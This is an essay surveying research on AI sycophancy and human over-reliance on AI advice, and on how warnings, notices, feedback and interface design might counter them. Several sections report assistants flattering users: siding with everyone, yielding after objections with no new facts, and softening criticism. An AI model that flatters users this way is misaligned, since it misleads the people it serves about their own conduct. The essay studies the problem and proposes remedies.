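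A researcher could test this explanation by first showing participants how the chatbot responds to other people. Participants who have seen it side with everyone have good reason to doubt that its support for them means much, though they might still think that only the others' praise was undeserved. Even those who recognize that the chatbot is flattering them might still be swayed, because research on human flattery suggests that it continues to influence people who know it is insincere.

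A warning could also give people a false sense of protection. They may feel that they understand how the chatbot works and examine its replies less carefully. If this effect were strong, people with a banner should have felt more in the right than people without one. The estimates are slightly in the opposite direction, and the intervals for the two warnings rule out an increase of more than 0.03 standard deviations. False reassurance might still offset part of a benefit, but there is no sign that the warnings did harm.

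A simpler possibility is that the warnings had little to undo because the chatbot may have barely changed people's views. People usually describe a quarrel from their own side, and many already think they were right before the chatbot replies. If its agreement doesn't change their minds, someone who ignores it will give the same answers as someone who believes it. The banner experiment can't test this because no group in it used a neutral chatbot. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with a neutral AI.

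If this is right, telling users to distrust the assistant is the wrong kind of help, because distrust removes an unreliable opinion without replacing it. To change their view of the quarrel, users would need to hear how it might look to the other person, but the chatbot in the banner experiment had instructions to take only the user's perspective.

### What a more specific notice could include

A warning that an assistant "may" agree with people who are wrong leaves out how often this happens. Even if the assistant always endorses users who were in the right, how much its endorsement should reassure a user depends on how often it also endorses users who were in the wrong.

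| Share of people in the wrong whom the assistant endorses | Justified confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 51% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% |

The middle row uses the average rate that Cheng and colleagues found in 11 models. The last row describes the chatbot in the banner experiment, which was designed to take every participant's side. The banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree with them, but an accurate banner would have said that it always would. A commercial developer could not honestly say that, since ordinary assistants sometimes disagree, but it could publish a measured rate.

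A rate would still not tell users which replies to doubt. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users had the same problem, and some still spiralled into false beliefs even though they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. A notice beside the reply where the assistant gives in to the user would be more precise. Suppose the parent with the job offer accepts it without telling their partner, then asks whether the partner's anger is unreasonable. The assistant says the partner had a right to be consulted. The parent objects, and the assistant agrees that the partner is overreacting. A notice beside that reply could read: "This answer changed after you objected, but you gave no new facts."

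None of these experiments tested such a notice. It would be better than a banner because it would appear only when the assistant had given way, and would concern this user's conversation instead of people in general. It would also appear often. On the benchmark with repeated pressure, Naveed and Fain's model scored 59.6 percent, and instructions to put accuracy first raised that to 81.9 percent. But the software would have to distinguish giving way from changing an answer for a good reason. If the notice appeared every time the assistant corrected itself, users would learn to ignore it or to distrust sound corrections.

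Much sycophancy also consists of leaving out criticism. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) compared seven models' judgments of the same behaviour when users described it as their own and when they described it as somebody else's. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism of the user, often by becoming noncommittal instead of agreeing outright. The effect was largest when the user seemed lonely or distressed. A notice attached only to statements of agreement would miss these noncommittal replies.

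Before answering, the assistant could judge the case as if it concerned a stranger, then tell the user if its reply to them is milder than that judgment. It could also consider how it would respond if the other person in the quarrel told the story. Researchers already run a similar test, giving models two opposing accounts of the same conflict to see whether they support both tellers. If the assistant would support both, a notice such as "I would probably have agreed with your partner too" would show the user something a general banner could not, that this particular endorsement did not depend on the merits of their case.

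Testing these notices properly would require changes to the old study design as well as another banner. Participants should rate their own conduct before and after the conversation, to show how far each person's view moved. One group should talk to a neutral assistant, to show how much influence there is to remove. The study would also need to include people who were in the right, because a notice that makes everyone doubt themselves would lead some to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

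### Changing the assistant instead

A developer who can detect when an assistant gives way to a user can often prevent it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant could include several perspectives in its replies, or ask questions that help users think the situation through before it offers a view. A warning can't supply those perspectives or questions.

Developers worry that users will like the result less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 percent of the time. Those who picked it were more likely to give as their reason that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

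Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that users' choices push assistants towards more harmful sycophancy, perhaps because their experiment offered only an even more flattering alternative to the ordinary assistant. However, the benefit of a franker assistant can be hard for users to see. When Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with an AI's feedback, the accuracy-first version led them to expand their drafts more than the mildly agreeable version did, but an AI grader scored the finished emails no higher.

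Some of what people like in an assistant's responses may not depend on agreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) studied receptiveness, which means acknowledging the other person's view and disagreeing without hostility. The researchers used accounts of conflicts in which an online community had blamed the writer. They gave models each account twice, once in the first person and once as a story about somebody else. On their measure of deference, 0.5 means the verdict doesn't depend on who is asking, and a higher score means the model favours the user.

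Three recent commercial models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. This seems to conflict with Rajtmajer's finding because the two studies measured different things. This one counted only the verdict, whereas Rajtmajer's also counted softened and withheld criticism. A model can reach the same verdict in both cases but word it so gently that the user misses it.

The researchers then tried to make two of the models more receptive. Asking for a more receptive style also moved their verdicts towards the user, with deference rising from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nearly all of this shift was avoided when the model first wrote its answer, then revised the wording with instructions to keep the original judgment. With this method, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, measured against the spread among human commenters,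 while deference ended at 0.48 and 0.50.

With this method, the assistant could tell the parent that wanting the promotion was understandable, but that the partner had a right to be consulted. The study measured which replies people preferred and what they expected from them, but not what they did afterwards. It is still unknown whether such a reply makes people more willing to apologise. A researcher could test this by repeating the banner experiment and giving one group the two-step assistant.

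## Telling users about their own tendency to over-rely

A user-bias disclosure describes the user, whereas a warning about sycophancy describes the assistant. The disclosure can take three forms. General education explains automation bias in advance, through a course or a short text. A notice at the moment of decision, such as a line beside an estimate, reminds the user that people often accept such figures unchecked. Personal feedback is based on the user's own record with the assistant. If the parent with the job offer had used the assistant before, it might report, "When we disagreed about a cost, you took my figure in nine of ten cases, and four of those nine figures were wrong."

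Education and notices give everyone the same message, whether or not they over-rely. Feedback can be tailored to each person, but only if the system has enough evidence about them. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee certain systems be helped to stay aware of automation bias, but this awareness is useful only if it improves their decisions.

### Teaching people about automation bias

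Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The others also read how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The extra reading took about three and a half minutes. All the students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles meant for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or solve the puzzle themselves.

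| | Introduction only | Introduction and limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. Students who read just the introduction accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14.5 points for those who read the longer text. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

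The sample was small, and the design may exaggerate the harm. When a student declined ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options, so a student who turned down a right answer could no longer solve the puzzle. Some students may have declined only because they wanted to work it out themselves. The longer text did not make students take more time to decide. Students who took longer over wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of right answers.

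Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by telling people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data. This may have worked because it told people where to expect errors. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

A later study of a longer course, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), was also more encouraging. It tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how chatbots fail and practised judging a prompt, checking the answer and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. The study compared 76 pupils who had attended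 with 40 who had not.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference for good prompts could be due to chance, so the study doesn't clearly show that the workshop made pupils reject what they should have accepted. But timetables, not random assignment, determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The study measured whether pupils noticed incomplete answers, which may be easier than noticing plausible false ones.

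Even much longer training leaves people vulnerable. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians averaged 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the physicians whose recommendations had not been altered. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have lowered the scores of those who did by more than the averages suggest.

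Asking people what they learned is a poor way to evaluate such training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group. But Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Puppart and Aru's students said the longer text had taught them to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its correct answers.

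### A notice at the moment of decision

A notice reaches people when they can act on it. The most familiar is the warning under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which such warnings failed. Strictly speaking, this warning is a process disclosure, because it mentions only the AI's errors.

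Telling users to be sceptical is closer to disclosing their own bias to them. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse as the task went on. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

The same message can also affect people differently. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered participants' trust in the models by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall did not make them more confident about when to rely on them. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident in their decisions, while those who knew less lost more trust and did not gain confidence.

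Some notices do seem to help. Puppart and Aru report that *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that an explicit reminder to verify the AI's answers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Such a reminder tells people what to do, but it can only work if they have some way of checking.

People may also accept bad advice because rejecting it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while extracting emissions figures from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Making corrections easier would address this cause more directly than a notice about automation bias.

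### Feedback from the person's own record

People have only a rough idea of how much they over-rely on AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of 0.355 between students' over-reliance and their own sense of it. Their self-assessments accounted for only about 13 percent (0.355 squared) of the variation in over-reliance. Personal feedback could therefore tell many users something new.

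Two earlier studies tested similar feedback, although neither told people how often they over-relied on an assistant. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied whether people use AI advice better once they see how good they are at a task. The 249 participants answered six logic questions with an AI that was right on four, then four practice questions, then another six. About half saw the correct answers to the practice questions, with explanations of their mistakes. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

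In the first set, people who overestimated their score followed the AI in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for people who estimated it correctly. People who overrate their ability may therefore rely on AI too little, and a warning about over-reliance would lead them to rely on it even less. But rejecting the AI's advice could also be what causes the overestimate, since rejecting good advice lowers a person's score and can make an otherwise accurate estimate too high.

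He and colleagues then looked at how people with wrong estimates changed after the feedback:

| | First six questions | Last six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people who had overestimated | 46% | 51% |
| Accuracy of people who had underestimated | 73% | 55% |
| Average error in estimated score (out of 6) | 1.67 | 1.14 |

He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators may have felt superior to the AI because they learned how well they had done. But much of the pattern could be luck. Suppose someone usually gets four questions right and always estimates four. If they happen to get six right, they count as an underestimator, and their score will probably fall next time with or without feedback. Luck could also have contributed to the improvement in estimates, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. When He and colleagues compared everyone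 who received the feedback with everyone who did not, they found no clear effect of the feedback on accuracy or reliance in the last six questions.

Later research suggests that low performers are not the only users who need correcting. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance whatever their level of skill, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. Asking people to think about their confidence may not be enough. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), this did not clearly improve how people used advice, but questions from the AI did.

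The other early study, *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024), showed people the unfairness in their own decisions. Participants predicted either which prospective tenants had high incomes or which loan applicants were unlikely to repay. From 459 people, the researchers selected 99 whose predictions favoured white people or men. Fifty of them saw only statistics on their own predictions, such as having predicted high incomes for 25.4 percent of white people and 12.2 percent of others. The other 49 also saw which details seemed to influence their decisions, which ones a fairer model would have used, and examples of people they should have judged differently.

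After five rounds of feedback, many participants in both groups treated people more equally, and neither method was clearly better. The experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed, because every participant received feedback, was told to be fair, and could earn a bonus for fairness. The researchers had also picked people whose first results were unequal, so some improvement was likely by chance.

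People given the extra guidance more often changed which details they considered, while many of those who saw only figures just adjusted how many people they picked from each group. Someone who learns that they follow 90 percent of an assistant's advice could similarly reject a few more recommendations at random, which would lower that percentage without improving their judgment.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes extending personal feedback to writing, where there is often no single right answer. It explores measuring the AI's influence by how similar a person's text is to the AI's, and suggests an interface that encourages writers to reflect on that influence.

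### When a human bias meets a model's errors

Over-reliance is one human bias that affects how people use advice. Another is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose a scan detects 80 percent of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of women have cancer, then out of 1,000 women, eight with cancer and 99 without it will test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 7 percent chance of having cancer, but many people, including doctors, put it far higher.

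von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, examined what happens when people prone to this error use a model that makes a similar one. Their 46 British participants decided whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, based on symptoms that all three can cause. The instructions explained that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants judged 60 cases with each of two AI tools. One had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other mostly from dengue cases. The researchers selected the cases so that each tool was right half the time.

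| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

By these measures, people relied too little on the dengue-heavy tool and resisted its errors fairly well, but it still influenced them. Compared with the balanced tool, its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. As the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice, whereas with the balanced tool they chose it less often.

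A useful notice for the dengue-heavy tool would tell users that it suggests dengue far more often than the disease occurs in Europe, and that people who use it start to suspect dengue themselves. A notice that people accept AI advice too readily would not have addressed this problem. Participants were already rejecting most of the tool's correct advice, and the notice would have given them no reason to question their own first answers, which the tool had begun to influence.

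The figure of 12 percent may be low partly because some participants reasoned sensibly from what they had been told. The researchers drew their cases from a dataset with equal numbers of the three diseases, so dengue was much more common in the experiment than in the description participants had read. Someone who rejected a correct diagnosis of dengue because of that description would count as under-relying.

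### What a system needs to detect deference

To give a user accurate feedback, a system has to distinguish someone who accepts advice without checking from someone who has good reason to trust it. Suppose a bookkeeper sorts 200 invoices into tax categories. The software records her first choice, shows her the assistant's, and records her final choice. Her first choice differs from the assistant's on 20 invoices, and she switches on 18 of them. If the assistant was right on those 18, each switch corrected a mistake, even though the pattern looks like deference.

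Suppose an auditor later finds that the assistant was right on 14 of the 20 and the bookkeeper's first answer was right on the other six. The table compares her with someone who also rejects two recommendations but picks them at random.

| | Bookkeeper | Random rejection, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (14 cases) | 14 | 12.6 |
| Followed wrong advice (6 cases) | 4 | 5.4 |
| Right in the end (20 cases) | 16 | 13.2 |

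The bookkeeper accepted four of the six wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 67 percent. Still, both recommendations she rejected were wrong, which suggests that she was checking. Twenty disagreements are too few to be sure, because someone who rejected two at random would pick two wrong ones about 8 percent of the time (6/20 × 5/19). Her true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. With 200 disagreements in the same proportions, that range would narrow to between 54 and 77 percent, and luck could no longer plausibly explain her choices. But she would have to sort 2,000 invoices to get that many disagreements, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

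Estimates of over-reliance can be very uncertain even with a large group of users. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers from physicians. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 65 percent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 51 to 78 percent. Physicians resisted 92 percent of wrong answers without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of those with one. Feedback based on an overall rate could therefore mislead a user who checks some kinds of answer carefully and accepts others too easily.

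The system also needs to know the right answers. These have to come from later results, an audit, or test cases mixed in with the real work, because if the system had known at the time that its advice was wrong, it could have given better advice. A second model could estimate the answers, but if it makes the same mistakes as the assistant, it will count the bookkeeper's correct objections as errors, and the feedback will encourage her to defer more. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties in an experiment by doing things a company can't do to its customers. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was usually wrong about film details so that following it could not count as sensible delegation.

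Users' behaviour can offer quicker clues to over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who over-relied more tended to skip reading the task carefully, copy whole paragraphs, and accept false statements even after hesitating. These signs suggest that someone isn't checking the output, but a person who copies a correct paragraph may have read it first. How often someone uses AI is a weaker clue. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance ranged only from 27 to 30 percent across different frequencies of use.

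On questions without a right answer, such as whether to take the promotion, the assistant could tell the parent that they had changed their mind to match its recommendation each of the last six times, but it could not tell them that this was too often.

### Objections to telling users about their biases

One objection is that many warnings would go to people who don't over-rely. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users over-rely, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 10 percent of the other 900. Of the 170 people it flags, 90 don't over-rely. A developer who considered only the 80 percent detection rate would be neglecting the base rate, as with the scan. The developer could require stronger evidence before showing a warning. If that left 50 correct warnings and nine false ones, about 85 percent would be correct, but half of the people who over-rely would get no warning.

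Users may also find it condescending to hear about their biases from a machine. Of the 50 people in Yang and colleagues' experiment who saw only figures about their unfairness, 14 objected to the standard of fairness behind the figures, and five were confident that they were already impartial. Yang and colleagues did not see the same hostility among people who also received guidance, although some of them doubted that the AI was fair. This suggests showing users evidence they can examine instead of telling them they are biased. The software could show the bookkeeper the four invoices where she abandoned a correct first answer. She could then see what the invoices had in common, or point out that the auditor was wrong.

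Detecting deference also requires a record of a person's mistakes and hesitations. An employer could use it to judge staff, and a company could use it to find customers who are easy to persuade. Developers could reduce these risks by making the feedback optional, keeping the record on the user's own device, and letting the user see and delete it. They could also withhold the record from the model that writes the advice. Cahyono's experiments with stored notes showed that a brief description of a user can change what an assistant tells them, and a note recording that the user rarely checks advice could do the same. These measures would not help much at work if an employer required staff to keep and share the record.

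The most serious objection to such warnings is that people may reject more good advice, and many already reject too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and accepted wrong advice in 15.3 percent, so they did worse than if they had always followed the AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found 46 cases in which students ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly, and 13 in which they followed an incorrect one. Professionals may be especially prone to rejecting good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors under-relied more than crowd workers when shown some kinds of AI suggestion.

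Text that makes users reject more right answers can still be worth using if accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. A doctor who ignores a correct suggestion may lose a few minutes on another test, while one who accepts a wrong diagnosis may injure the patient. If Puppart and Aru's text had the same effect on users of an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, they would reject about 22 additional right answers for every wrong one they avoided. The text would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

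A better approach is to tell users where they over-rely. If the four invoices the bookkeeper got wrong were all for foreign purchases, the software could suggest that she check the assistant's category for foreign purchases and continue as before with the rest. To test this, researchers would need to tell some users their overall rate of over-reliance and others the specific pattern, then count how many right and wrong recommendations each group rejects.

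## Choosing when to disclose and what to leave out

An assistant can give its childcare estimate before or after asking for the parent's own. It can add a recommendation or give only the figures, and it can attach a notice to every answer or only to a few. These choices may change what the parent decides, even when the facts are the same.

### AI summaries before and after the reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on scales from 1 to 5.

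The summaries came from Amazon's website, but the researchers edited each into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. They paired these with positive or negative reviews so that the two agreed on two products and conflicted on the other two. The table shows how far participants' feelings moved towards the summary's verdict, calculated from the study's statistical model for someone with an average earlier rating.

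| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary had more than twice the effect when it came before the reviews as when it came after them. The reviews influenced participants about equally in either position, and participants sided more with the reviews when the two sources conflicted. Only the summary's influence clearly depended on its position, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as anchoring on whatever comes first.

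Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because of the rating scale. A seller's description probably leaves people with a good opinion of a product, and someone who rates it 4 out of 5 can later lower the rating by three points but raise it by only one. The analysis adjusts for the earlier rating but not for this difference. Real summaries are also usually more balanced than the edited ones, and nobody in the study spent their own money.

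The summary may have more influence in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. Everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, which could correct a misleading impression from the summary, but a shopper can read the summary and stop there. Online shops and search engines often put the summary at the top, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that workplace and educational software may also display AI recommendations before users have formed a view.

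### Telling people afterwards what moved them

Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

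This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a source can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a shopper's rating falls from 4 to 2 after they read a negative summary, and stays at 2 after they read four angry reviews. The shopper could reasonably call the reviews most helpful because they confirmed the summary's unsupported claims.

Wang and colleagues propose showing people, after the fact, how the source they said they preferred compares with the one that influenced them. For example, a shop could tell a shopper, "Your rating fell by two points after the AI summary and did not change after the reviews." Nobody has tested this proposal. Wang and colleagues argue that disclosures designed to reduce trust in AI would do little for people like their participants, who were already sceptical of the summaries.

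To do this, the shop would have to ask for a rating at every step. The message could also mislead, since the same shopper's rating might have dropped two points after the reviews if those had come first. A fairer version would randomise the order for many shoppers and report how much it changed their ratings on average, though that would no longer describe the individual shopper.

### An algorithm that chooses when to show support

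Another option is to show information only when it is likely to improve the decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, developed an algorithm that learns to do this when support, such as a model's prediction, can be shown for only a limited share of cases. It learns from past cases with known answers. For each one, it needs the details that people saw, a decision by someone who had the support, and a decision by someone else who didn't. From these records it estimates the value of the information in each new case x:

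VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀ is the chance that a person gets the case wrong without the support, and r₁ is the chance with it. If the budget is 30 percent, the algorithm shows the support in the 30 percent of cases where this value is highest, but leaves out any where it is negative. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that this rule is the best possible if the values are known exactly. With estimated values, the rule can do worse than never showing the support, but they prove a limit on how much worse.

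The algorithm estimates people's error rates separately for each possible right answer, since support can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. Suppose showing people a model's prediction cuts the share of fraudulent emails they miss from 30 to 10 percent, but raises the share of legitimate emails they wrongly reject from 20 to 35 percent. Whether to show the prediction then depends on how likely the email is to be fraudulent.

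| | Suspicious email | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is fraudulent | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of error without support | 26% | 22% |
| Chance of error with support | 20% | 30% |
| Value of the support | +6 points | −8 points |

The researchers first tested the algorithm on records of earlier human decisions. In one task, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with a model's answer as support. In the other, they sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with a list of likely labels as support.

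| | Accuracy, never shown | Accuracy, always shown | Algorithm's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, with a 30% budget |
| Images | 77% | 85% | 86%, with a 90% budget |

The test set had 200 emails and 240 images, so the algorithm's lead over the better simple policy is only about four emails or two to three images, and these are its best results across nine budgets. A more informative comparison is with the more obvious rule of showing support whenever a model's prediction was uncertain. On emails, that rule did not beat showing nothing at any budget, because support does not always help with hard cases. On images, it matched the algorithm only when the budget was at least 80 percent.

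Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 people in total. Each person classified 20 emails or images and could get support on at most 6 or 14 of them. For some participants, the algorithm chose when to show support, and the others asked for it when they wanted it. On images, the algorithm's group got 80 percent right, compared with 77 percent for the other group. On emails, the algorithm's group had no advantage (82 percent compared with 83).

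One possible reason is that people were less willing to follow advice they had not asked for. On emails, they followed 85 percent of the advice that appeared automatically and 96 percent of the advice they had requested. But people tend to ask for help when they don't know the answer, so they would probably follow it anyway. If participants had always followed the advice the algorithm showed them, they would have got 85 percent of the emails right, which is still not clearly better than the group that chose for itself.

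Neither live study had a group that always saw the support or a group that never did, so the evidence that the algorithm works better than those policies comes only from the old records. The algorithm also can't be used on questions like the parent's choice about the promotion, which have no right answers to learn from. But a developer could use the same calculation to choose when to show a warning about factual errors, by comparing how often people err with and without it.

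### How a recommendation shifts the threshold for risk

Even advice that a person understands perfectly can lead to a worse decision. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a mathematical model to explain how this can happen. A judge has to detain or release a defendant, and a tool recommends one or the other. Suppose detaining someone who would not have offended counts as a loss of 1, and releasing someone who offends counts as a loss of 3. If p is the chance that the defendant would offend if released, the judge should release when 3p is no more than 1 − p, that is, when p is at most 25 percent.

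Suppose a mistake feels twice as bad to the judge if it went against the tool's recommendation. The judge may fear criticism or an audit, or may regret such a mistake more. The threshold then depends on what the tool recommended.

| Tool's recommendation | Calculation | Judge releases if the risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 1 / (1 + 6) | 14% |
| None | 1 / (1 + 3) | 25% |
| Release | 2 / (2 + 3) | 40% |

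A judge who has weighed all the evidence, including what the tool's advice reveals, and puts the risk at 20 percent should release the defendant. But if the tool has recommended detention, the judge will detain, for fear of being blamed more for a mistake that went against the tool. Publishing the tool's accuracy would not prevent this, because the judge has not misjudged the risk, and a warning about automation bias would not remove the fear of blame. A court could address the cause more directly by not treating a mistake as worse when it went against the tool.

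The designer can also change the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if judges are afraid to overrule "detain", the tool should generally recommend detention less often than it otherwise would. The tool can also output "don't know" in borderline cases, where a recommendation contains little information but still shifts the threshold. They prove that a tool with this option can always be designed so that decisions are at least as good as those of the judge alone or the tool alone. Without the option, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no advice.

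In this model, if the judge already sees the tool's estimate of the risk, adding an explicit recommendation can only distort the decision. Similarly, the assistant could tell the parent that childcare would cost about $6,300 and the promotion would bring in $6,000, without adding that they should decline. The parent might still read a recommendation into the figures, as a doctor might take a high risk score to mean "order the test". McLaughlin and Spiess show that when doctors read scores this way, withholding the score in borderline cases can improve decisions, although the doctor loses some information.

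These results are theoretical. They assume that people interpret both advice and silence correctly, and that nobody blames them for mistakes they make when the tool is silent.

### How people respond when the AI withholds advice

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to such silence. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to manage debt, each with two sound options and two or three poor ones. One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise when it judged its input useful. This group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, but the researchers had picked those two at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

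People who rated their own financial skills in the top 30 percent switched to the AI's recommendation 53 percent of the time if it had sometimes been silent, compared with 38 percent if it had always given advice. For everyone else, the rate was 68 percent with the sometimes silent AI and 73 percent with constant advice, a difference that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to mental effort. They say confident users tire of comparing the AI's view with their own, while less confident users have to work harder without its help.

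Confident participants may have resented being corrected when they were right, rather than the amount of advice. The AI stayed silent on two turns for one group, but on two turns it told the other group to choose the second of two sound options, even if they had already chosen the first. The confident group also had only 115 people.

In the last two decisions, the AI also advised people who had picked one sound option to pick the other, so switching did not always improve their choice. An exploratory analysis suggests that the AI's silence made confident people more willing to switch when they had something to gain. If so, a developer could let users choose how often the assistant volunteers advice, since a single setting may suit confident users and frustrate the rest.

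### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it instead of accepting the first answer they see. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of doing this. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

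Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. It combines the forcing designs because their results did not differ detectably.

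| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, at about 67 percent compared with 72. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice, and describes it as requiring extra effort. Forcing therefore involves the same trade-off as warnings that make people reject good advice along with bad.

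People who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when it was wrong, so a company that chose designs by satisfaction scores might reject the safer one. Forcing may also help some users more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved results on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, only among people who enjoy mental effort. But they and the other participants all became much better at identifying the right ingredient to remove.

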